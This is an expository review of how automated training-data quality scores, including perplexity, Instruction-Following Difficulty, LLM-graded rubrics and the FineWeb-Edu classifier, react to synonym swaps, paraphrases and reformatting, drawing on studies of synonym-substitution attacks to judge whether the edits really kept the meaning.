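# Robustness of Training-Data Quality Scores to Changes in Wording

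## How automated scores choose training text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers rarely train on all the text they can collect. An automated system gives each text a number, called a quality score, which developers use to decide whether to include the text in the training data.

Some quality scores change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, for example by replacing a word with a synonym. Such scores may reward surface features like wording, length or format, leading developers who select by them to collect text written in one style. The direct evidence is limited to one published example of a synonym swap and one large study that reworded web pages and scored them again. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of how the scores work.

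### Why developers discard most text

In pretraining, a model learns from raw text such as web pages, books and code to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Instruction tuning comes later and uses a far smaller set of instructions paired with good responses to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Pretraining takes nearly all the computation. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining an Italian and English model took about 235,000 of roughly 250,000 total GPU hours, while the fine-tuning at the end took about 4,000.

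Most raw training text comes from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. A lot of it is menus, adverts, duplicated pages and gibberish. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train on only a limited number of tokens, so low-quality pages take the place of better ones.

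The first pass is usually a set of crude rules that drop, for example, very short or repetitive pages. Albalak and colleagues point out that these rules rely entirely on surface statistics and do not judge content. Quality scores are meant to judge content, so it would be a problem if they also responded to surface features. In 2024, Albalak and colleagues still considered it an open question whether quality filters help, since the builders of several well-known datasets had not used them.

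### Three families of score

The oldest of the three in common use relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

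Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step. Text that the model predicts well has low perplexity. Because perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text, a developer can favor a particular kind of text by choosing the model. One well-known filter, described by Albalak and colleagues, scores text with a simple model trained on Wikipedia. Paragraphs with low perplexity are those that resemble Wikipedia, and the filter's designers assume that the rest are worse.

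A filter that favours low perplexity can keep poor text and reject good text. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that such a filter kept questions without answers and passages that repeat common phrases. The same filter rejected a detailed description of an art installation in Manchester, probably because its word combinations were valid but rare. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), a variant for instruction tuning, divides the perplexity of a response given its instruction by its perplexity without the instruction.

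A second approach is the prompted rating, a quality score that a developer obtains by having a language model grade a text against written criteria. In the Ask-LLM method, the developer gives a model the candidate text and asks whether it contains an informative signal for pretraining. The prompt states that an informative text should be well-formatted, contain some usable knowledge of the world and have no harmful content. The model may answer yes or no, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes", which can take any value from 0 to 1. When Sachdeva and colleagues, who proposed Ask-LLM, tested it, models trained on the texts it picked did better than models trained on the full dataset, even when only a tenth of the texts were kept. Those models were small (800 million parameters at most), and the method needs one LLM call for every candidate text, which becomes expensive at the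 scale of the web. AlpaGasus and DEITA apply LLM grading to instruction-tuning data.

A quality classifier is a small, fast model trained on labelled examples, so it can score a whole corpus with less compute than prompting an LLM to rate every document. The labels can come from a trusted reference set. For example, a developer might train the classifier to distinguish Wikipedia and books, labelled as good, from random web pages, labelled as bad. The choice of reference set matters a great deal. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing classifier whose good examples are instruction-style data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The paper cites a finding that this kind of classifier can beat Ask-LLM when its examples are carefully chosen. The labels can also come from an LLM's ratings, so that the classifier learns to predict the rating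 a prompted LLM would give. FineWeb-Edu is the best-documented case of this second approach.

### How Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face extracted from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu is the subset that a classifier judged educational. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure step by step in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

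Penedo and colleagues first drew 460,000 random pages from a single crawl (450,000 according to the classifier's documentation) and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open LLM from Meta, grade each one from 0 to 5 for educational value. The LLM adds up points according to criteria in the prompt. A page earns the first point for containing some basic information on educational topics, even among adverts, and the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula coherently. The fourth requires, among other things, "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth a style that is easy to follow. The LLM writes a short justification before it gives the total. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at primary and grade school level so that the LLM would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

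Penedo and colleagues then trained a linear formula to reproduce the LLM's grades, using 410,000 of the graded pages. The formula's input comes from an existing embedding model, which turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its text. They left that model unchanged. They round the formula's output to a whole number and keep pages that score 3 or more. The effective cutoff is therefore a raw score of about 2.5, and two pages whose raw scores differ by a few hundredths can end up on opposite sides of it. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

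Hugging Face's documentation, *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, includes a table comparing the classifier's rounded scores with the LLM grades it imitates, on 46,867 pages held back from training. By a count from that table, the classifier would keep 3,513 of the pages, and the LLM gave about 76% of those a grade of 3 or more. The classifier would keep only about 62% of the 4,339 pages that the LLM graded 3 or more. Hugging Face reports an F1 score, which combines these two rates, of 82%. This looks too high. The 82% is probably an average over both decisions, since the same counts give an F1 of about 68% for the pages to keep and 97% for the pages to discard.

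Most of the errors are on pages next to the cutoff, where a small change in score is most likely to change the decision. The classifier scored 1,473 pages at 2 that the LLM had graded 3, and 757 pages at 3 that the LLM had graded 2. Hugging Face also warns that the classifier might overfit to academic-looking content at the higher scores, which suggests that it may partly reward the look of a text.

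According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web report on the same project, the cutoff of 3 removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, identical except for their data, on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the model trained on plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. Both gains were large for a change in data alone. Its score was slightly lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

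Other groups have adopted FineWeb-Edu's method. NVIDIA offers a similar classifier trained on the same text samples, but with grades from a different LLM, Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct. Emami Gohari and colleagues had Mixtral grade 600,000 pages with a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's and used the results to help train their own classifier. Any sensitivity to wording in such scores would therefore affect more than one dataset.

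### Fixed thresholds and top-k selection

Selecting training text requires a rule for acting on the scores. FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed threshold, keeping every text that scores above it, however many there are. Sachdeva and colleagues use top-k selection for Ask-LLM, ranking all the texts and keeping the best-scoring fraction, whatever the scores are.

Changes in scores affect the two rules differently. If a developer reformats every page in a collection and all the scores rise by half a point, top-k selection still chooses the same pages because their ranking hasn't changed, but the dataset selected by a fixed threshold grows, possibly by a lot. Hugging Face also released a version of FineWeb-Edu with a cutoff of 2, one point lower than the original, which increased the dataset from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens. If only one page's score rises, a fixed threshold can change only whether that page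 is included. Under top-k selection, a page that moves up into the chosen fraction also pushes another page out.

Some developers use a random cutoff instead of a fixed one. The filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, compared each document's score with a random draw, so a few low-scoring documents got in. Albalak and colleagues think this is reasonable because no reference set contains examples of everything worth keeping. With a random cutoff, a small change in score only shifts a document's odds of being kept.

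The choice of cutoff depends partly on how much text the developer needs. Emami Gohari and colleagues object that filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which rely on a single classifier and remove around 90% of the data, leave too little for the long first stage of pretraining, where a model normally sees each text once or a few times. Their own combination of filters keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

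### Two meanings of "quality"

It is still unclear what these quality scores are supposed to measure. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus definition of data quality, and much of the confusion comes from using the word "quality" to mean two different things.

The quality of a text can mean its merit as a reader or a rubric would judge it, such as whether it is grammatical, informative and well reasoned. It can also mean usefulness for training, which is measured by downstream performance, or how well a model trained on the selected data does on later tests. Xie argues in *What is data quality?* that only the second should be called quality, and that it is not a property of single texts. In his example, the highest-scoring page on the web has a million copies, so a developer who selects the million best-scoring texts gets only that page. Removing duplicates solves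 the literal case, but a score computed from one text at a time still cannot account for what the rest of the dataset already contains.

FineWeb-Edu mixes the two meanings, merit and usefulness. Its grading prompt describes a narrow kind of merit, value for teaching schoolchildren. Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff for usefulness. They trained models on the text kept at several thresholds and picked 3 because it gave the best average results. Usefulness also depends on what the model is for. When they measured how well their models predicted other kinds of text, the FineWeb-Edu model did better than the plain FineWeb model on scientific papers (a perplexity of 23.4 against 32.3) and worse on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8).

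The criteria in FineWeb-Edu's prompt include clear writing, and those in Ask-LLM's include good formatting, so a rewording that makes a page clumsier or breaks its layout should lower its score, even if the page still says the same thing. But if the score is meant to measure usefulness for training, no rubric can show whether the lower score is right. Testing that requires training models on the texts each version of the score would select and comparing how they perform.

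## Which edits keep the meaning, and whether quality should stay the same

If rewording a page changes its quality score, the change is a fault only if the edit kept the page's meaning and pages with the same meaning deserve the same score. Either assumption can fail. People who judged automated synonym swaps by hand often found that the meaning had changed, and several published rubrics deliberately reward form.

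### Types of edit

A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording or format of a text but not what it says. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the two versions must be true in exactly the same circumstances. This standard covers only factual content, so tone, emphasis and reading difficulty can still change.

A synonym swap, the smallest of these edits, replaces single words. A paraphrase rewrites whole sentences. The mildest kind keeps the main words and changes only the grammar, as when "Anna loves Benjamin" becomes "Benjamin is loved by Anna". Reformatting changes layout, capital letters or punctuation. It can affect every line without changing any words, as when someone breaks a paragraph into bullet points.

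A change of register or dialect usually alters a text the most, because it changes vocabulary, grammar and tone together. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) turn Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee" into "Am I gonna compare thee". They count the meaning and grammar as intact, though a reader might suspect tampering. Whether the meaning is intact is debatable, since "shall I" asks whether to do something and "am I gonna" asks whether it will happen.

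The order is only rough, and a single bad synonym can do more harm to the meaning than a complete change of layout.

Typos, stray characters and cut-off sentences belong in a separate group. Morris and colleagues accept that misspellings can preserve meaning, because readers can usually work out the intended word. But misspellings also damage the text, so a quality score that falls after someone adds typos may be working as its designers intended.

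### How a synonym pipeline works

Much of the evidence on automated synonym swaps comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which researchers alter a text until a classifier gets it wrong. Chiang and Lee (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* A program lists candidate replacements for each word and chooses which word to replace first. It then swaps words one at a time until the classifier's answer changes, checking each new version against constraints such as a minimum similarity to the original.

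Standard sources of candidate replacements include WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and word embeddings, which place related words close together. A program can also blank out the original word and have a language model fill the gap.

Kostić and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite each text with suitable synonyms while keeping the meaning and any specialist terms. The model also had to list every swap it made, which makes the edits easy to inspect. For a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, they told the model to leave that phrase unchanged. A separate pipeline changed only the grammar. A parser found sentences that could take a given transformation, such as active to passive, and the LLM then rewrote them.

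Kostić and colleagues gave 23 LLMs original and edited versions of test questions. On MMLU, the synonym swaps lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.6. They conclude that LLMs depend more on familiar words than on grammatical structure. Because they edited test questions and not training data, their results are not direct evidence about quality scores.

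That conclusion depends on the swaps having kept the meaning, and the paper reports no human check of them. In one of its own examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the pipeline changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong answer from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so replacing their words with synonyms doesn't preserve what they refer to. A student who knows Maslow's work could probably still guess the right answer, but the question has become harder for reasons that have little to do with shallow reading. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the same model that made the swaps, scored 9.3 points lower on the edited questions.

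Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones. This could be because the edits removed terms that the larger models had learned. It could also be because the smallest models were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

### Whether the edit kept the meaning

Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change a sentence's meaning, mainly because words have several senses. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for the sense of "recommend" used there, but also "urge" and "advocate" for another sense. A program that ignores senses may pick any of the three.

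Chiang and Lee classified all 26,600 word substitutions in 4,140 news texts altered by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidate replacements from WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word in its context, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which usually broke the grammar. Software identified each word's sense, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the mismatch is far too large to be explained by labelling errors.

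The other sources of candidates did worse. Among the top 30 candidates for a word, word embeddings supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and a language model filling in a blank supplied 0.08. This isn't surprising, because a word can fit a blank and mean something else.

Automatic checks catch only some bad swaps. Chiang and Lee found that similarity between word embeddings was very good at separating synonyms from antonyms, but only slightly better than chance at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Similarity between whole sentences was hardly more useful, because replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Most of the sentence stayed the same either way. When they introduced an average of 4.4 verb errors per text, a popular grammar checker reported about one.

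Human judges are a better check if researchers ask them the right question. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier studies often asked whether two texts were "similar". Two long texts that differ in a few words look similar even when those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. The two attacks they examined scored 3.28 and 2.70.

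The number of swaps matters too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate single swaps from four attacks, shown with a few words of context. For the best of the four, TextFooler, the judges leaned towards agreeing that the meaning had survived in only 24% of cases. If each swap keeps the meaning with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ swaps in a text keep it with probability

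$$P(\text{all } k \text{ swaps keep the meaning}) = p^k$$

If each swap preserves meaning with probability $p = 0.24$, a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of keeping its meaning. Averaging over the number of words that each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve meaning. This is an approximation because swaps in the same text are not independent, but they argue that it overstates how often attacks preserve meaning.

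Even in a much better pipeline, where 95% of swaps keep the meaning, a page with 20 swaps has only about a 36% chance that all of them do. One wrong word may not change a long page's quality score much, but it can easily reverse the verdict of a one-sentence film review. Still, a researcher who rewords whole pages should assume that most of them contain some change in meaning.

Some words are interchangeable only in certain contexts. "Average" and "mean" are synonyms in arithmetic, where swapping them gives the one published example of a changed perplexity-based score, but "a mean teacher" usually describes an unkind teacher, not an average one. Specialist terms are even harder to swap. In law, robbery differs from theft because it involves force or the threat of it, and in medicine, a cardiac arrest is not a heart attack. "Myocardial infarction" does mean "heart attack", but swapping one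 for the other changes who can understand the text.

### Why a search for score changes finds bad swaps

Many of these figures come from attacks, which keep only the edits that changed a classifier's answer. This selection makes the swaps that remain worse than the full set of swaps tried.

To see why, suppose that 800 of 1,000 swaps keep the meaning and 200 change it. Suppose also that a fairly good score changes after 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, since swaps in the second group change what the text says. A search for swaps that change the score would then return 40 that keep the meaning and 80 that don't. Swaps that change the meaning would be a fifth of the pool but two thirds of the results.

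*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes a human check that fits this pattern. The researchers worked with classifiers that label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They started with an ordinary sentence and a pair of synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and searched for a slightly altered version of the sentence in which swapping one synonym for the other would flip the label. This altered sentence, which they called a vulnerable example, didn't have to keep the original's meaning, because the test concerned only the swap made inside it.

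Zhang and colleagues then took 100 successful searches and asked people to judge the sentiment of each sentence before and after the swap. The judged sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the ordinary sentences and 71% of the vulnerable ones. They report these figures as the share of sentences that kept their meaning, but keeping the same sentiment is a weaker requirement. With 100 sentences in each group, the 14-point gap could be off by about ten points in either direction.

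The comparison is useful because the synonym pair stayed the same and only the surrounding words differed. The search chose those words so that swapping the synonyms would change the classifier's prediction. One review compared a film to a bad high school production of *Grease*. After the search replaced "grease" with "musicals", changing "bad" to "unhealthy" moved the prediction from negative to positive. "Unhealthy" doesn't mean "bad" when it describes a school production, so it's hard to call the different predictions a mistake.

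Searches also tend to find rare words. In the news data that Hauser and colleagues used, the median word TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the classifier's training set, and the median replacement appeared 18 times. Three of the four attacks showed this pattern. A search for swaps that raise perplexity would probably also select rare words, because a language model assigns low probability to words that were rare in its training data.

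Small edits can also add up. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can end up far from the original while passing every check. When Hauser and colleagues instead compared each version with the original, with the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar check, which reduced TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

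So most of the apparent fragility came from bad edits, but some of it was real. In one of the cases that Morris and colleagues still found under the stricter rules, changing "film" to "films" flipped a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Searching for swaps that fool a classifier doesn't always produce poor ones, either. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that people who tried to do this chose replacements significantly closer to the original words than nearly all the automated attacks it compared did.

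It is safer to make the edits without looking at the quality scores, so that edits aren't selected for their effect on the scores. The same selection can still happen afterward. If a researcher rewords 10,000 pages blindly and then studies the 100 whose scores moved most, those 100 will contain more than their share of bad edits. A human check on a random sample of all the pages would miss this, so the pages whose scores moved most need a separate check.

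### Whether the same meaning deserves the same score

Replacing a word with a perfect synonym can still change a passage's correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. The same problem applies to quality scores, because many of them measure form as well as content.

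In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) have a model rate each text on 14 criteria. They found the criteria by giving GPT-4 documents with unusually high or low perplexity and asking it to explain what made them unusual. The criteria include accuracy and coherence, but also style consistency, structural standardization and grammatical diversity. If someone rewrites a varied page in short, uniform sentences, the page may keep all of its content, but we should still expect a lower rating for grammatical diversity.

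Peng and colleagues checked their prompt against human ratings of 20 documents, half chosen to be clearly good and half clearly bad, and found over 95% agreement. This shows that the prompt's ratings separate good pages from bad ones, but not how they respond to small edits.

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, specify in more detail what should count. They had an LLM rate texts for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and trained a small classifier on each set of ratings. Readability depends on vocabulary, sentence structure, grammar and spelling. Cleanliness concerns the "literal characteristics" of a text, and the prompt calls for complete sentences instead of phrases and lists. Professionalism is the amount of expertise a reader needs, and the LLM must ignore writing style, grammar, spelling and punctuation when rating it. Bad spelling in an expert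 article should therefore lower its readability score without affecting its professionalism score.

The prompts also list things that should never affect a rating: the language of the text, its length, and any placeholders that protect private data. Edits that change only these should therefore leave the score the same. The cleanliness prompt contradicts this on length, since one of its criteria is that the content be long enough to show a clear structure and theme.

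Zhuang and colleagues combine these ratings with 21 other measures into one weighted score, choosing the weights to reduce the prediction errors of models trained on the selected text. Some of the measures are pure surface statistics, including one based on uppercase letters, which has a weight of 4.9%, compared with 3.9% for readability. Changing a page's capitalization can therefore change its combined score by design, even if no reader would think the page better or worse.

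A rubric may also reward form only at certain levels. FineWeb-Edu's style requirement, for instance, starts at a grade of 4, one point above the cutoff for inclusion in the dataset. A rewording that makes a page slightly less elegant could justifiably lower its grade from 4 to 3, but it shouldn't remove the page from the dataset.

Two pages with the same content may differ in how useful they are for training, and some developers have reported gains from training on rephrased text.

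### Edits that should move a score, and edits that should not

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that tests language models by changing their inputs. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. For example, a classifier that labels tweets about airlines as positive or negative should give the same answer when "Cuba" is changed to "Canada". A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the result more positive.

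Neither test needs labeled correct answers, because both compare two outputs of the same model. This suits quality scores, for which nobody has a correct answer. The tests also found faults in commercial products. In Google's sentiment model, switching locations changed the prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase made it more positive in 34.6%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's typo and synonym changes for LLMs.

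The same edit can belong to different tests depending on what the score measures. Ribeiro and colleagues use typos for invariance tests, since a misspelled complaint is still a complaint. For a readability score, a page full of typos is a directional test, and the score should fall. The wording of Zhuang and colleagues' prompts is specific enough to work out what should happen after several kinds of edit. These are expectations, not experimental results:

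| Edit | Professionalism | Readability | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact synonym, equally familiar | Same | Same | Same |
| Technical term replaced by its everyday name | Same or lower | Higher | Same |
| Many spelling errors added | Same | Lower | Not specified |
| Prose broken into a list of phrases | Same | Not specified | Lower |
| Adverts and links removed | Same | Not specified | Higher |
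| Accurate translation into another language | Same | Same | Same |

Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" could lower a text's professionalism score and raise its readability score, and both changes would be correct. The sum of the two scores might not change, so a stable total can hide real effects of wording.

It is harder to decide whether the score should stay the same when the dialect changes. The readability prompt penalizes grammatical errors without specifying which dialect's grammar to apply, but it also excludes the language of the text from the rating. A developer who regards dialect as part of the language would expect the same score after someone rewrites a page from standard English into a regional dialect, while one who wants a model that writes standard English might expect a lower score. The developer has to choose which result to expect before running the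 test, because otherwise any result can look reasonable afterwards.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. CheckList's tests with added phrases count a result as a failure only if the sentiment score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1, which allows for small fluctuations. The readability prompt similarly allows a text with the top score to contain minor errors. Adding fifty typos to a long article should change its rating, but adding one should not.

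## Why one changed word can move a perplexity-based score

People use some words more often than others with exactly the same meaning, so replacing a common word with a rarer synonym tends to raise a text's perplexity.

Swapping one word changes perplexity more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose someone replaces one token in a text of $N$ tokens with a synonym that the model considers 100 times less likely, and the other probabilities stay the same. The average negative log-probability rises by $\log(100)/N$, or about $4.6/N$. This raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by 26%, but that of a 1,000-token web page by only about half a percent, so a single swap has little effect on a filter that scores whole web pages.

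*Echoes in AI* (2025), a study of repetitive plots in LLM-written stories, includes a small test of rewording whole texts. Researchers had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human-written stories and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. Perplexity fell by 15% on average, perhaps because language models can easily predict each other's prose. The order of the stories by perplexity also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. With only ten stories, that isn't statistically distinguishable from no relation. Paraphrasing like this could therefore change which texts are selected, whether by a fixed threshold or by top-k.

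*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports a similar problem with edits to the reasoning that LLMs write before answering. The researchers tried to estimate each edit's strength from the change in the tokens' negative log-probabilities. Paraphrases, which they had assigned a strength of zero, produced the largest change. This is probably because a paraphrase replaces words in every step of the reasoning, while a stronger edit may replace only a few words. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) avoids using perplexity to check paraphrases because perplexity responds to surface variation.

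### Instruction-Following Difficulty, token by token

IFD ought to be less sensitive to wording than plain perplexity. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to separate the difficulty of following an instruction from the difficulty of the response itself. A response full of rare words has a high perplexity with or without the instruction, and dividing one perplexity by the other cancels much of this effect.

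For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\right)}{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before token $t$. Dividing two exponentials means subtracting their exponents. Both sums run over the same tokens, so we can subtract them token by token. Let

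$$D_t=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

be the gain in log-probability of response token $t$ from seeing the instruction. Then

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t\right)$$

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) uses this form to examine each token's contribution. A token with $D_t=0$ is equally likely with and without the instruction. If $D_t=0.69$, the instruction doubles the token's probability, and if $D_t$ is negative, the instruction makes the token less likely.

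The token form shows that a synonym should change the score only if it changes how much the instruction helps predict the text. If the new word is 100 times less likely than the old one both with and without the instruction, both log-probabilities fall by 4.6 and $D_t$ stays the same.

Swapping a word in the instruction can change the first term of $D_t$ for every token in the response, but the perplexity without the instruction stays the same. Swapping a word in the response changes $D_t$ for the new word and can change it for every later token, because the new word is part of their context.

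Rare words can also gain more from the instruction. A probability can't exceed 1, so $D_t$ can't exceed $-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$. A word with a one-in-ten chance without the instruction can gain at most 2.3, while a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance can gain up to 6.9. The cancellation fails when the instruction contains the same rare word as the response, because the model can almost copy the word and the gain may come close to this limit.

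The original IFD differs slightly from this one. Li and colleagues divided the average negative log-probabilities (the losses) and not the perplexities. Much the same team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, switched to perplexities, and Fu and colleagues follow them. In the same notation, the original score is

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}}(x,y)=1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}D_t}{L(y)}$$

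where $L(y)$ is the average loss without the instruction. The two versions reach 1 at the same point but can rank examples differently. An average gain of 0.1 always gives 0.905 in the perplexity version. In the loss version it gives 0.95 if $L(y)$ is 2 and 0.80 if $L(y)$ is 0.5. A rare synonym that leaves every $D_t$ unchanged still raises $L(y)$, so it can still move the loss version.

### Why high scores count as good and scores of 1 do not

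A high IFD means that the instruction does little to make the response predictable, so the model can't yet connect the two. Li and colleagues look for high scores because, they argue, a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly has to learn to follow instructions. If an instruction already makes the right response easy to predict, the model has little left to learn from that example.

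They tested this by training models on the lowest-scoring examples. Those models did worse than models trained on random examples or on examples chosen only for variety, so low scores seem to identify less useful examples, at least in the Alpaca dataset.

At a score of 1 or more, the average $D_t$ is zero or negative, so the instruction doesn't make the response easier to predict on average. Li and colleagues take a score above 1 as a sign that the response doesn't match its instruction. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also treats 1 as a natural boundary that needs no tuning, when selecting training examples for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

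The IFD cutoff at 1 puts the examples developers want most next to the ones they discard. An example that scores 0.99 ranks near the top, while one that scores 1.01 is discarded, even though the formula has no jump at 1. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, which is close to the reason for discarding scores above 1.

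At this stage, the Verilog filter discards examples that score 1 or more and keeps the rest, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.85 makes no difference. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) also discards examples that score 1 or more, but then keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of the rest, so the same fall could remove an example. A rise from 0.99 to 1.01 would remove the example under both rules.

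The tasks with the highest and lowest IFD scores suggest that words shared between an instruction and its response affect the score. *Superfiltering* reports that the most common verb and noun pairs in Alpaca's instructions included "write story" and "generate list" among the 5% with the highest IFD, and "rewrite sentence" and "edit sentence" among the lowest 5%. Li and colleagues think that high scores go to tasks that need creativity and low scores to tasks that mostly follow rules. Copying could produce the same pattern, since an edited sentence repeats most of the words in its instruction, and the model can easily predict words it has already seen.

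### From "average" to "mean"

Fu and colleagues give the only published example of a synonym swap that changes IFD. It comes from Alpaca-GPT-4, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. The instruction is to find the average of 1, 4, 7 and 10. The response gives the method, which is to add the numbers and divide by how many there are, and the answer, 5.5.

Fu and colleagues replaced every "average" with "mean", once in the instruction and twice in the response, and the IFD fell from 0.988 to 0.848. The answer is still 5.5, and the change avoids the faults that spoil many automated word swaps.

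In the token form, a score of 0.988 corresponds to an average $D_t$ of about 0.012, and a score of 0.848 to about 0.165. The response has roughly 80 tokens, so the total gain from seeing the instruction rose from about 1 to about 13. Several tokens probably contributed to this rise. For a single token to account for all of it, its $D_t$ would have to rise by about 12, so the factor by which the instruction multiplies its probability would have to grow about 160,000-fold.

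The score probably fell partly because "mean" is a less common way to begin an answer than "average". Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives "average" a 1 in 100 chance of following "The" and "mean" a 1 in 1,000 chance, and that with the instruction, it gives the word used there a 1 in 2 chance. These numbers are invented but plausible. $D_t$ would then be 3.9 for "average" and 6.2 for "mean". Over 80 tokens, this difference alone would lower the score from 0.988 to 0.960, about a fifth of the fall that Fu and colleagues found. The rest would have to come from the word's second appearance and from changes in the tokens around it. Fu and colleagues changed the instruction and the response together, so we can't tell from their example how much each change contributed.

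The original version was also close to rejection. Its total gain was only about 1, so a rewording that lowered the $D_t$ of one token by 1 would have brought the score to the cutoff. To do that, the rewording would only have to make the token about 2.7 times less likely given the instruction.

Fu and colleagues conclude that high scores may sometimes reflect surface features rather than quality. The example shows that a harmless swap can change the score a lot, but not which of the two scores better measures the example's worth. Both may be correct as IFD defines them, since the instruction does help more in predicting the rarer word. Fu and colleagues also don't report whether the lower score would have kept the example out of a selected dataset.

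They also don't report how often this happens across a dataset. They didn't reword all of Alpaca-GPT-4 because rule-based swaps need expensive human checks, and having an LLM write 30 versions of every example would take more than 1.5 million calls. Their method instead adds small random changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. This takes fewer resources, but it produces no readable synonyms, so it doesn't measure that rate either.

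### Short responses are the most exposed

IFD averages over tokens, so one changed token counts for more in a short response. If the $D_t$ values of a response rise by $\delta$ in total, the new score is

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{old}}\times e^{-\delta/T}$$

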